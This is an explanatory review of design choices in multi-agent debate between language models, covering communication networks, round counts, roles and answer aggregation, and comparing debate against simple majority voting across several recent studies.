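# Design variables in language-model debate: who sees whose messages, how many rounds, which roles, and how the answer is chosen

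## What a debate between language models is and which parts of it can be varied

In language-model debate, which most papers call multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, then read one another's answers and answer again for one or more rounds. A fixed rule then turns their last answers into one. The idea comes from human discussion, where one participant may notice a mistake that another has overlooked. Debate requires no training and no access to a model's inner workings, because it uses only the text that the models receive and write.

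Research on the method began in 2023. In the systematic survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) found 14 papers from that year, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025, although their search ended that July. They count a system as debate only if two or more AI agents discuss the same task and can put forward opposing arguments over several rounds. This excludes a single model that criticises its own draft and a pipeline in which each model does a different part of the job. Here, an agent is one running instance of a language model that gives its own answer in the debate, so three agents may be three copies of one model.

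In their survey, Motger and colleagues count roughly a dozen choices that anyone building a debate has to make, including who reads whose answers, how many times, and when to stop. They conclude that in most systems these choices follow convention, and that few researchers have compared the alternatives.

### The standard procedure

Much of that convention goes back to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). In their procedure, each agent first writes out a solution to the question on its own. A program then copies the other agents' solutions into a new prompt for each agent and asks for an updated answer, which may be the same as before. The program repeats this step as many times as the experimenter has chosen. If the agents still disagree at the end, the group's answer is the one that most of them give. Du, Li and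 colleagues describe this last step in the text only in the 2024 conference version, which has the same title.

An invented example in the style of their arithmetic task shows what each agent reads. Three agents, A, B and C, go through two exchanges on the question "What is the result of 4 + 6 × 7 + 3 − 2 × 5?", whose correct answer is 39.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: reads | the question | the question | the question |
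| Round 1: answers | 39 | 59 (adds the final 10 where it should subtract) | 45 (takes 6 × 7 to be 48) |
| First exchange: reads | B's solution (59), C's solution (45) | A's solution (39), C's solution (45) | A's solution (39), B's solution (59) |
| First exchange: answers | 39 | 39 (finds the sign error) | 45 |
| Second exchange: reads | B's new solution (39), C's new solution (45) | A's new solution (39), C's new solution (45) | A's new solution (39), B's new solution (39) |
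| Second exchange: answers | 39 | 39 | 39 (corrects the product) |

The final vote is unanimous for 39. A vote after round 1 would have been a three-way tie. The code released by Du and colleagues breaks ties by choosing the first answer in the list, so the group would have been right only because A comes first.

The table does not show that the released code adds every new message to the agent's running conversation and keeps the earlier ones. When C writes its last answer, its prompt therefore contains the question and six full solutions, two of its own and two from each of the other agents. The solutions that C receives in each exchange always come from the previous round, so it makes no difference which agent the program calls first.

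Only the agents themselves check the arithmetic in this procedure. If B had found C's working more convincing than A's, two agents would have answered 45, and A might have switched to it too. Du and colleagues saw some debates in which every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still ended on the right one, and others in which the agents settled on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

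Their main results come from three agents running gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an OpenAI model from March 2023. On 100 arithmetic questions, a single agent got 67.0% right and the debate got 81.8%. On 100 grade-school word problems, the single agent got 77.0% and the debate 85.0%, each with a standard error of about four points. The gap on the word problems is therefore about one and a half times its own standard error, assuming the two runs are independent. Debate also generates several answers, so a vote over independent answers is a stronger baseline than a single answer.

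### Notation, and how to count rounds

In round 1, each agent answers independently. In each later round, called an exchange, agents read messages before they answer. A debate with $N$ agents and $T$ exchanges has $T+1$ rounds and produces $N(T+1)$ answers, or nine in the example.

The network is a set $E$ of directed links, where the link $(j,i)$ means that agent $i$ reads agent $j$. Its density is the number of links divided by $N(N-1)$, the number possible. Write $x_i^{(t)}$ for the full message of agent $i$ after $t$ exchanges, reasoning included, and $y_i^{(t)}$ for the bare answer in it. The update step is then

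$$x_i^{(t)} = F_i\left(q,\; h_i^{(t-1)},\; \{x_j^{(t-1)} : (j,i)\in E\}\right)$$

where $q$ is the question, $h_i^{(t-1)}$ is the agent's own conversation so far, and $F_i$ stands for the model together with its instructions. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different messages on different runs. Finally an aggregation rule $A$ gives the group's answer:

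$$\hat{y} = A\left(y_1^{(T)},\dots,y_N^{(T)}\right)$$

Under majority vote, $A$ returns the most frequent answer, even if fewer than half of the agents gave it. In the standard procedure, every agent reads every other agent's messages, so the density is 1 and each exchange delivers $N(N-1)$ messages, or six for three agents and 90 for ten. This is one reason researchers have looked for networks with fewer connections.

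Papers define a round differently. Du and colleagues label the independent answers "Round 1" in their figures and describe their main setting as three agents with "two rounds of debates". That means one exchange if the independent answers count as round 1, but their released code doesn't confirm this. Their script for generating answers to the word problems runs one independent answer and one exchange, while the script for scoring those answers opens a file whose name suggests three rounds. The published 85.0% may therefore come from one exchange or two. The arithmetic script uses two agents and two exchanges. In the slides of a later talk, *Multiagent Scientific Reasoning Systems*, Du (2026) numbers the independent answers "Round 0" in a diagram and "Round 1" in a worked example. For three agents, "two rounds" could mean six answers or nine. The ambiguity can also shift the apparent point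 at which more debate stops helping, so all counts below are in exchanges.

### What each design variable fixes

The symbols above have gaps that a designer must fill, and each gap is a design variable.

| Variable | What it fixes | In the standard procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Group | $N$, and which model each agent runs | three copies of one model |
| Network | the links in $E$, and whether they change during the debate | everyone reads everyone, throughout |
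| Speaking order | whether agents answer at the same time from the previous round's messages, or in turn, so that later speakers also read the current round's | at the same time |
| Message content | how much of $x_j$ reaches the reader: the full text, a summary, the bare answer, or the text with a confidence score | the full text |
| Number of exchanges | $T$, or its upper limit | one or two |
| Stopping rule | the condition that ends the debate before the limit | none |
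| Roles | instructions that make $F_i$ differ between agents, and any extra agents that steer, summarize or decide | none |
| Aggregation rule | $A$ | majority vote |

The variables are defined separately but can interact. For instance, in a group of ten where each model reads the full messages of most of the others, the text can exceed what a model can take in, so Du and colleagues had to use summaries for larger groups.

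Motger and colleagues surveyed 141 papers and found 151 distinct debate designs. Most of their percentages are shares of those designs. Agents pass on their messages unaltered in 86.1% of designs and in summarized form in 10.6%. The network stays fixed in 88.7% and connects every agent to every other in 72.2%. That last figure needs care because it includes two-agent debates, where full connection is the only way for both agents to talk to each other. Speaking order is split much more evenly, with agents answering simultaneously in 47.0% of designs and one at a time in 42.4%. All agents run the same model in 81.5%, and 27.8% mix models. These add up to more than 100% because some papers try both.

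The survey calculates majority vote's 46.4% share from the 97 designs that formally define and implement a way of reaching the final decision, not from all 151. Majority vote accounts for 45 of the 97, which is about 30% of the full set. Consensus accounts for 20.6% of the 97, and a judge's evaluation of the arguments for 13.4% (13 designs). Across all 151, however, a judge has the final say in 39.1% (59 designs). Many judge-based systems therefore probably fall outside the 97, and the 46.4% makes voting look more dominant than it is. All of these shares measure only how common a design is. A design that 86% of systems use may still be worse than the alternatives, and few of the papers compared them.

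### Terms that are easy to confuse

A moderator steers the debate while it runs by giving turns, summing up, or declaring the discussion over. A judge takes no part in the debate and picks the final answer from the transcript. Judges appear in 38.4% of the designs that Motger and colleagues surveyed, and moderators, which they also call leaders, appear in 17.2%. Some systems give both jobs to one agent, and papers then use the two names inconsistently. Du and colleagues describe the coordinating agent in a well-known 2023 system by Liang and colleagues as a moderator, while the survey quotes Liang's own description of it as a judge that "manages the debate process". If a system with such an agent does better, the gain may come from the steering or from the final choice, and researchers can tell which only by removing one of the two and testing again.

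A stopping rule decides when the debate ends, and an aggregation rule decides what the answer is. *MALLM* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025), a software framework for varying one part of a debate at a time, puts both under the heading "decision protocol". Grouping them makes sense because a consensus protocol ends the debate when a set share of agents agrees and returns the answer they agree on. The framework offers thresholds of more than 50%, more than 66% and 100%. In the worked example, two of three agents answer 39 after the first exchange. The two lower thresholds would end the debate there, after six answers. The strictest would require a second exchange, which would bring the total to nine answers and give the same result.

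Majority vote doesn't determine when a debate stops, so someone has to set the number of rounds $T$ or add a separate stopping rule. A consensus protocol stops when the agents agree, but they may never do so. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, notes that almost all systems therefore cap the number of iterations. A system that reaches its cap without agreement still needs an aggregation rule to choose the answer. Tillmann also finds that papers use "consensus" and "majority voting" loosely, and reserves "consensus" for cases in which no agent disagrees with the proposed solution.

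The word "debate" covers two kinds of procedure. In cooperative debate, such as Du and colleagues' procedure, agents may revise their answers, and the method works only if they move toward the correct one. In adversarial debate, each agent defends an assigned answer before a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a form of this in 2018, in which a human assesses the agents' arguments, as a way for people to check AI systems more capable than themselves. Du and colleagues distinguish their work from that proposal because their agents adjust their answers and need no outside assessor.

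Cooperative debate fails when agents give up correct answers, while adversarial debate fails when the judge prefers the better advocate to the better case. An aggregation rule that suits one form may not suit the other. If the designer assigned the agents' positions, counting them only reproduces that assignment. In one fake-news detector that Motger and colleagues describe, the prosecution and defence even swap sides between rounds. Some systems fall between the two forms, requiring one agent to object whatever its own view while the others can change their positions. Most of the experiments on networks, rounds and voting concern cooperative debate.

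### The benchmarks that recur

Nearly all of those experiments measure accuracy on a few public question sets.

| Benchmark | What it contains | Score from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade-school arithmetic word problems with one number as the answer | near 0% |
| MATH | problems from school mathematics competitions, with free-form answers | near 0% |
| MMLU | four-option questions from 57 school, university and professional subjects | 25% |
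| GPQA | four-option graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts | 25% |
| StrategyQA | yes-or-no questions that need several unstated steps of reasoning | about 50% |
| CommonsenseQA | five-option questions about everyday knowledge | 20% |

An accuracy of 60% is thus a modest result on StrategyQA and a much better one on GPQA. The answer format also affects the debate. On a yes-or-no question, three agents always produce a majority, and an agent that doubts its answer has only one alternative. On an arithmetic problem, three agents can give three different numbers, and an agent with a wrong answer may switch to another wrong one.

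## What voting achieves without any exchange of messages

Du and colleagues' debate outscored a single answer, but the final vote may explain some or all of that lead. A vote-only baseline separates the effect of voting from the effect of the messages. Agents answer without seeing each other's answers, and the most common answer is chosen. When every answer comes from the same model, researchers call this self-consistency.

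Comparing a debate's final answer with a vote over its own round 1 answers shows what the messages changed. A vote over independent answers, generated with the same total computation as the debate, shows what that computation could achieve without messages. Three agents that answer in round 1 and again after each of two exchanges produce nine answers, so the matched vote needs nine independent answers, and round 1 supplies only three.

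Tests of almost every design variable need a vote without messages as a control. An extra agent adds a voter as well as messages to read, and an extra round adds one more answer per agent. If accuracy rises, only a comparison with a vote over the same number of answers can show whether the messages contributed. Comparing two debates with each other can't show this, because a sparse network can beat a dense one merely by reducing accuracy less, while both score below a vote that uses a fraction of the compute.

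### How a vote raises accuracy

If five agents answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right with probability 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.68. With nine agents, this rises to 0.73. But if each agent is right with probability 0.4, the majority of five is right with probability only 0.32. Voting makes the model's most likely answer even more likely, so it corrects occasional mistakes but reinforces systematic ones.

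With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half of the votes. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, write $\beta$ for the probability that an agent is right and $c_w$ for the share of its errors that fall on the most common wrong answer. The correct answer is the likeliest one when

$$\beta > (1-\beta)\,c_w, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \beta > \frac{c_w}{1+c_w}.$$

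On a four-option question, this threshold ranges from 25%, if errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, to 50%, if they all fall on one. On an arithmetic problem, different mistakes usually give different numbers, so the threshold can be much lower and voting can work very well.

Copies of one model also tend to fail on the same questions, which limits what extra votes can add. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two agents' votes, Nguyen and colleagues treat $n$ agents as equivalent to

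$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+\rho(n-1)}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.25, five agents are worth 2.5 independent votes, nine are worth three, and no number of agents is worth more than four.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that the probability of a vote picking the correct answer approaches 1 as the group grows, provided that agents answer independently and are more likely to give the correct answer than any other. Their bound applies only when $N > K/\Delta^2$, where $N$ is the number of agents, $K$ is the number of possible answers and $\Delta$ is the correct answer's lead in probability over the runner-up. With four options and a lead of 20 percentage points, that means more than 100 agents. For groups of three or five, the value of voting has to be measured by experiment.

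### Debate against voting on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues ran that experiment with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and, separately, five copies of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, both small open models released in 2024. They tested the standard fully connected network and two alternatives. In the sparse network, the agents form a ring and read only their neighbours' responses. In the centralized network, a central agent collects the others' responses and writes the updated answer. Each debate ran for two, three or five exchanges. As a control, they took a vote over the five agents' independent answers.

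| Average accuracy over seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote over five independent answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Fully connected: 2 / 3 / 5 exchanges | 73.8 / 71.1 / 70.5% | 69.3 / 67.9 / 67.6% |
| Sparse: 2 / 3 / 5 exchanges | 73.3 / 72.2 / 71.6% | 69.9 / 67.9 / 67.5% |
| Centralized: 2 / 3 / 5 exchanges | 65.5 / 66.1 / 66.7% | 60.9 / 60.5 / 56.7% |

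Voting had the highest average for both models, even though it used only five answers per question, while the fully connected debate used 15 after two exchanges and 30 after five. The table also shows why debates should be compared with a vote and not only with each other. With Llama, the sparse network scored 0.6 points higher than the full one after two exchanges, but still 2.5 points lower than the vote.

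These averages give each benchmark equal weight, whatever its size, and this matters a great deal for Qwen.

| Benchmark (questions) | Qwen: vote | Qwen: 2 exchanges | Llama: vote | Llama: 2 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetics (100) | 99.0% | 76.0% | 89.0% | 82.0% |
| GSM8K (300) | 94.0% | 88.7% | 87.3% | 79.3% |
| MMLU, professional medicine (272) | 79.4% | 80.5% | 82.0% | 78.7% |
| MMLU, formal logic (126) | 54.0% | 55.6% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
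| HellaSwag (300) | 80.3% | 80.3% | 69.3% | 67.7% |
| CommonsenseQA (300) | 83.0% | 85.7% | 78.0% | 72.7% |
| HH-RLHF (300) | 48.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| Average of all seven | 76.9% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 69.3% |
| Average without Arithmetics | 73.2% | 73.4% | 69.7% | 67.2% |

The debates in this table are fully connected. In HellaSwag, models pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, and in HH-RLHF, they pick which of two texts is more helpful or less harmful. Every method scores close to the 50% expected from guessing on HH-RLHF, so those results are little evidence about either debate or voting.

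Arithmetics has 100 of the 1,698 questions but counts for a seventh of the average, and it accounts for debate's entire deficit with Qwen after two exchanges. Without it, the vote scores 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. That small lead is doubtful because another table in the paper lists the same debate's formal logic score as 52.4% instead of 55.6%, which would lower the debate's average to 72.9%. After five exchanges, debate's average without Arithmetics falls to 71.1%, about two points below the vote. With Llama, the vote still leads by 2.5 points after two exchanges when Arithmetics is excluded, helped by clear leads on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. The evidence against debate is broader for Llama than for Qwen, whose two-exchange results amount to a tie on six benchmarks and a large loss on one.

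Larger models gave similar results, though in fewer tests. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the fully connected debate scored 94.0% after two exchanges. On HellaSwag, the vote scored 86.7% and the debate 86.3%. With three GPT-4 agents, debate and voting scored within 1.6 points of each other on all four benchmarks.

The way a program reads the final answers can determine whether voting or debate scores higher. When Choi and colleagues told agents to end with their answer in a fixed format, Qwen2.5-7B scored 87.1% on GSM8K as a single agent, 94.0% with voting and 88.7% with debate. With the answer-reading method from Du and colleagues' work, the scores were 66.2%, 67.0% and 75.3%, respectively. Debate probably did better with this method because an unreadable answer cannot count towards a vote, while a debating agent gets more chances to give a readable one. Formatting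 may therefore explain some of debate's early advantage.

### Why exchanging answers might leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for their results. They represent an agent's inclination towards each possible answer by a positive number, which acts like a count of past evidence. The agent draws a set of answer probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those counts as its parameters, then draws an answer using those probabilities. Averaged over both draws, the probability of each answer is its share of the counts. An agent with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one therefore has a belief of 0.6 in the right answer and gives it with that probability.

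In an exchange, the agent adds one to an answer's count for each agent that gave it. If it reads $n$ answers, its own included, and $c$ of them are right, its belief moves from $p_{t-1}$ to

$$p_t = \frac{a_{t-1} + c}{s_{t-1} + n}$$

where $a_{t-1}$ is its count for the right answer and $s_{t-1}$ is the sum of all its counts. Now suppose that the agents it reads have, on average, the same belief in the right answer as it has. It can then expect $c$ to equal $n\,p_{t-1}$. Since $a_{t-1} = s_{t-1}\,p_{t-1}$, the expected new belief is

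$$\frac{s_{t-1}\,p_{t-1} + n\,p_{t-1}}{s_{t-1}+n} = p_{t-1}.$$

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. It may rise or fall at any step, but its expected next value equals its present value. Copies of one model in a fully connected network meet the condition because they start with the same counts and all receive the same answers.

In a group of five such agents with counts (3, 2), every agent sees the same five answers in each exchange, and the number of correct answers determines its new belief.

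| Right answers among the five | Probability | New counts | New belief in the right answer | Chance that a new vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | (8, 2) | 0.8 | 94.2% |
| 4 | 25.9% | (7, 3) | 0.7 | 83.7% |
| 3 | 34.6% | (6, 4) | 0.6 | 68.3% |
| 2 | 23.0% | (5, 5) | 0.5 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 7.7% | (4, 6) | 0.4 | 31.7% |
| 0 | 1.0% | (3, 7) | 0.3 | 16.3% |
| Average, weighted by probability | | | 0.6 | 66.7% |

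The average belief is still 0.6, as the theorem requires. The last column shows the accuracy of the group's vote, which the theorem does not cover. The vote is right 68.3% of the time before the exchange and 66.7% afterwards, because the same lucky or unlucky set of answers has influenced all the agents and their votes are no longer independent. In this model, then, an exchange leaves each agent as accurate as before but makes the group's vote slightly worse.

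### Whether the premises hold

Real agents read each other's reasoning as well as their answers, but the model counts every answer equally, whether the reasoning behind it is sound or contains an obvious error. In the worked example of the standard procedure, agent B corrected itself because it found a sign error, which it could not have done by counting answers. Accuracy should rise during a debate if sound reasoning persuades more often than faulty reasoning, and fall if confident mistakes persuade more often. The theorem assumes that neither has an advantage, and supporters and critics of debate disagree about whether one does.

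The condition on peers also fails when agents differ in skill. If two agents have counts of (9, 1) and (1, 1), their beliefs in the right answer are 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.7. After one exchange in which each agent reads both its own message and the other's, their expected beliefs are 0.867 and 0.6, which average 0.733. The average rises because the more accurate agent also has the firmer belief, so its belief falls by less than the other's rises. If the less accurate agent had the firmer belief, the average would fall. Choi and colleagues show that the pooled belief of a group with mixed skill stays level when every agent reads every other and all hold their beliefs equally firmly.

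Their accuracy figures fit the theory only in part. For the fully connected debates, they report the agents' average individual accuracy and describe it as essentially flat. Qwen's average on professional medicine does stay at about 80% throughout, but on formal logic it falls in every round, from 49.4% to 44.9%, 42.5%, 41.6% and 40.5%. A martingale can drift on a single question, but over 126 separate questions the rises and falls should largely cancel out.

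A larger change in accuracy may have occurred before the first round listed in these figures. Qwen averages 54.0% on Arithmetics in that round, while single agents answering independently scored 81.4% in the main results. The two scores should agree if the round contained the independent answers, so it most likely follows the first exchange. On that reading, accuracy fell by 27 points on Arithmetics before the flat lines begin, and by about 10 points on GSM8K, from 87.1% to 77.4%.

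A more direct test supports the theory better. Choi and colleagues took sparse debates on formal logic, ran the next round five times from the same starting point, and compared the agents' average accuracy before and after. Across three rounds and two models, the six changes ranged from a fall of 0.5 points to a rise of 2.3. The martingale is a reasonable approximation there, even though a ring does not strictly satisfy the theorem's condition. It works best as a null hypothesis. There is no reason to expect an exchange to help unless something makes correct answers spread more readily than wrong ones.

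Choi and colleagues tested two changes to how agents update their answers. In the first, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In the second, each agent adopts the majority answer with 30% probability and otherwise answers afresh. Both raised Qwen's average after two exchanges in the fully connected network from 73.3% to about 76.3%, but voting without any debate still scored higher, at 76.9%. Both rules pull agents back towards the majority, so they probably help mainly by preserving what the vote had already achieved.

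A third variant uses the answer key to freeze any agent that answers correctly. It reached 82.9% accuracy after five exchanges. Choi and colleagues treat this as an upper bound on what better updating could achieve. Some of the gain comes from freezing lucky guesses. The same rule raised accuracy to 59.7% on HH-RLHF, where agents do no better than chance.

### Three agents against nine independent answers

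Choi and colleagues gave the vote fewer answers than the debate, whereas Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, gave both the same number. They tested 23 open models from 11 families, with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. In each debate, three copies of one model answered independently, then answered again after each of two exchanges, for nine answers in all. The control was a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same model.

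A single agent averaged 80.4% across arithmetic, GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, with 100 questions each, while the debate averaged 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. Debate and voting were statistically indistinguishable on every task except CommonsenseQA, where voting scored 80.6% and debate 78.3%. If the debate had been compared only with a single agent, its four-point gain would have appeared to come from discussion.

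With equal numbers of answers, voting and debate generated almost the same amount of text. The debating agents also read each other's solutions, however, so debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total. The debates took 1.6 times as long to run. A voting control matched on total tokens, including those read, could therefore have used many more than nine answers.

To see where debate's gains arise, Ferreira and colleagues varied the number of exchanges in ten three-agent teams, each made up of different models.

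| Exchanges (answers per question) | Arithmetic | GSM8K | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (3) | 93.5% | 91.7% | 74.1% | 79.2% | 84.6% |
| 1 (6) | 98.3% | 93.2% | 76.4% | 81.0% | 87.2% |
| 2 (9) | 99.2% | 94.0% | 76.8% | 79.6% | 87.4% |
| 3 (12) | 99.2% | 94.3% | 77.0% | 79.7% | 87.5% |
| 4 (15) | 99.2% | 94.5% | 75.6% | 78.6% | 87.0% |

The first exchange added 2.6 points, and the next three added nothing on average. The number of answers also doubled during the first exchange, from three to six. The ten teams have no votes over the same number of independent answers at each step, but a larger set of 80 mixed teams allows a comparison after two exchanges. These teams scored 88.4% with debate, while a vote over nine independent answers from the same models scored 89.4% (95% interval for the difference: 0.5 to 1.6 points).

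Across the study, agents changed wrong answers to right ones about twice as often as the reverse, so the strict martingale fails here in debate's favour. But voting over the same number of answers was at least as accurate. Real corrections in an experiment's transcripts are therefore not enough reason to prefer debate.

Two technical faults nearly changed the conclusion. Some models that write long chains of reasoning ran out of context, the amount of text they can handle at once, and returned empty answers in later rounds. This made debate look 1.8 points worse than voting. When Ferreira and colleagues reran the affected debates with enough room, the gap shrank to less than 0.1 points. On GPQA, a limit on output length cut off some models' independent answers, which made debate look 3.2 points better. With the limit corrected, debate scored 54.3% and voting 54.9%, again a tie.

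### Reading peers against rechecking one's own answer

A debating agent reads its peers' messages and also reconsiders the question. A vote over independent answers involves neither, so comparing debate with such a vote cannot show which of the two matters. To separate them, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran groups of ten identical agents through three rounds, or two exchanges, and took a vote at the end. In one control, agents received the same request to revise but saw only their own previous answer. In another, they read reasoning that other agents had written about unrelated problems.

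The tests used GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and less familiar numbers, and a selection of difficult MMLU subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

| Benchmark and model (questions) | One agent, one answer | Peer debate | Unrelated reasoning | Own answer only | Tokens: debate ÷ own answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B (1,017) | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 3.4 |
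| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B (100) | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 2.2 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B (100) | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 3.3 |
| Hard MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B (100) | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 2.8 |
| Hard MMLU, Ministral-3-8B (100) | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 2.2 |
| Hard MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B (100) | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 2.7 |

Peer debate scored below isolated self-correction in all six rows and used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, according to the paper's text, though its token counts put the lowest ratio at 2.2. On GSM-Hard, debate with Qwen more than doubled the accuracy of a single answer, but agents that never saw a peer's work did slightly better, so most of the apparent benefit of debate in that row comes from revising and voting.

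Qwen also scored higher after reading about unrelated problems (63.2%) than after reading about the problem it was solving (58.8%). Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that the unrelated texts were coherent solutions, which may have supplied useful arithmetic steps or a clearer answer format. The result is still evidence against the idea that peers help by discussing the question itself.

The size of these differences is less certain than the published margins of error imply. The margins of about 5.5 points on the 100-question tests are what 300 independent observations would give, which is consistent with counting three runs of each question as independent. Repeated runs show how much the model's answers vary, but they don't add as much information as new questions would. The two Llama differences are not statistically significant even by the paper's own tests. Qwen's GSM-Hard result, tested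 on 1,017 questions, is the most secure.

The debate's format may also have weakened it. Agents saw at most 140 tokens of each peer's reasoning, so an excerpt could easily have left out the decisive step. They saw the most confident peers first, and on GSM-Hard they had only 350 tokens in which to answer. Ten agents reading short excerpts did worse than ten agents working alone, but debates with full messages could turn out differently.

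### When reading takes room away from reasoning

Limits of this kind are the subject of Nguyen and colleagues' theory. They consider an agent with a fixed window of $W$ tokens that must hold both what it reads and what it writes. If the question takes $q$ tokens, fixed instructions take $c$, and each peer's message takes $m$, an agent in a group of $n$ has

$$g(n) = W - q - c - (n-1)m$$

tokens left for its own reasoning. An agent that takes part in a vote without exchange has $g_{SC} = W - q - c$, however large the group.

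Accuracy depends on that remaining room. When Nguyen and colleagues capped the length of a single agent's answers, accuracy stayed near zero until there was enough room for a solution, then rose steeply and levelled off at a ceiling $p_{\max}$. They write $\phi(g)$ for the fraction of that ceiling that an agent reaches with $g$ tokens. Reading peers can pay only if it raises the ceiling, by some amount $\Delta p_{\max}$, enough to make up for the lost room:

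$$\Delta p_{\max}\,\phi(g(n)) > p_{\max}\left(\phi(g_{SC}) - \phi(g(n))\right).$$

This depends strongly on the window, as an invented example shows. Suppose the question and instructions take 250 tokens, each message takes 300, and the ceiling is 80%. With five agents and a window of 2,000 tokens, a voting agent has 1,750 tokens for reasoning, while a debating agent, which also reads four messages, has 550. If the voting agent can then reach 99.5% of its ceiling and the debating agent 86%, the messages must raise the ceiling by about 12.5 points before debate can win. With a window of 8,000 tokens, the two agents have 7,750 and 6,550 tokens for reasoning. Both can nearly reach the ceiling, so almost any useful information in the messages would be enough for debate to win.

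Nguyen and colleagues tested the theory on five open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, using GSM8K, MATH, CommonsenseQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder ten-option version of MMLU. Each debate had one exchange of messages. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of the 980 combinations of model, task, window and group size. In a paired statistical test, voting was significantly better in 57% of the combinations and debate in 0.5%, while neither was significantly better in the rest.

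That 93% partly reflects how many small windows the study included. With a window of 1,200 tokens, voting led by 42 points on average, but many debating agents had almost no room left to answer. Excluding the most extreme cases reduced the lead to 13.7 points, and by 6,000 tokens it was below one point. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B, Nguyen and colleagues found no measurable difference at windows of up to 32,000 tokens. The theory predicts no collapse as the group grows if messages do not reduce an agent's room for reasoning.

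A large window removes the main handicap of debate but does not give it an advantage. Nguyen and colleagues also measured directly whether reading a peer's messages raised accuracy when the room for reasoning stayed the same. Across four combinations of model and task, the effect was small, positive in some and negative in others. This agrees with the ties Ferreira and colleagues found once they gave every model enough room.

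### Where debate did better

In Choi and colleagues' experiments, debate beat voting mostly on multiple-choice knowledge questions. With Qwen, fully connected debate scored 85.7% on CommonsenseQA and voting scored 83.0%, a difference of eight questions out of 300. When the agents had different professional personas, debate scored 84.2% on professional medicine and voting scored 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272. In both cases, debate used 15 answers and voting used five. Ferreira and colleagues matched the number of answers and found that voting beat debate on CommonsenseQA across their 23 models, so the extra answers may explain debate's earlier lead.

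Some models gained much more from debate. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests, Mistral-7B scored 55% on GSM8K with debate and 40% with the nine-answer vote. On GSM-Symbolic, which alters the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, it scored 52% with debate and 29% with the vote. A lead of that size on two sets of problems is unlikely to be due to chance. The vote barely changed the model's single-answer scores of 43% on GSM8K and 27% on GSM-Symbolic, so debate may have helped it complete or format solutions it otherwise got wrong.

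Debate's other large leads over voting look like faults in the voting control. Phi-4-mini scored 96% on arithmetic both alone and in debate, but only 67% with the vote. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3.5-9B scored 72% alone, 76% in debate and 61% with the vote. If a model is usually right, a vote over nine of its answers should not do worse than a single answer, so these results suggest that the voting runs used less favourable settings or that length limits cut off some answers.

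Debate's clearest win over voting at a matched budget came from mixed groups of five agents, built from four different models with the weakest one included twice. On MMLU, 20 such groups beat votes over 15 independent answers from the same models by 2.8 points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.6). Of the 20 per-task comparisons between mixed groups and votes, this was the only one in which debate was significantly ahead. On GSM8K, the same groups scored 1.25 points lower than the vote.

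## Who sees whose messages

The topology of a debate is its network of links, and the density $D = |E|/(N(N-1))$ is the share of possible links that are present. In most debate networks, linked agents read each other's messages. Papers on such networks often count each linked pair once instead of twice and write $D = 2|E|/(N(N-1))$, which gives the same value.

The table compares the common networks for six agents that answer at the same time. Connected agents read each other's messages in every network except the random one. The last column gives the slowest case.

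| Network | Who reads whom | Messages read per exchange | Density | Exchanges for a claim to reach everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | everyone reads everyone | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Ring | each agent reads its two neighbours | 12 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Star | a central agent reads the other five, who read only the centre | 10 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Chain | agents stand in a line and read whoever is next to them | 10 | 0.33 | 5 |
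| Tree | one agent at the top, two below it and three below those; each reads the agents directly above and below | 10 | 0.33 | 4 |
| Random | each agent reads two others, drawn afresh for every exchange | 12 | 0.4 | usually 2 or 3 |

Suppose agent A finds a decisive argument in round 1. In the full network, the other five agents all read it in the first exchange. In the ring, only A's two neighbours do. The next agents along read it in the second exchange, and the agent opposite A reads it in the third. Agents see only what their neighbours write, so two agents in turn must repeat the argument before it reaches the one opposite A, and either could drop or garble it.

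Density determines how much the agents read, and therefore the cost, but not how fast information travels. The star, chain and tree have the same density, yet a claim needs two to five exchanges to cross them, depending on the network. Density also depends on group size. A ring has a density of $2/(N-1)$, which is 0.22 for ten agents and 1 for three, because a three-agent ring is the same as the full network.

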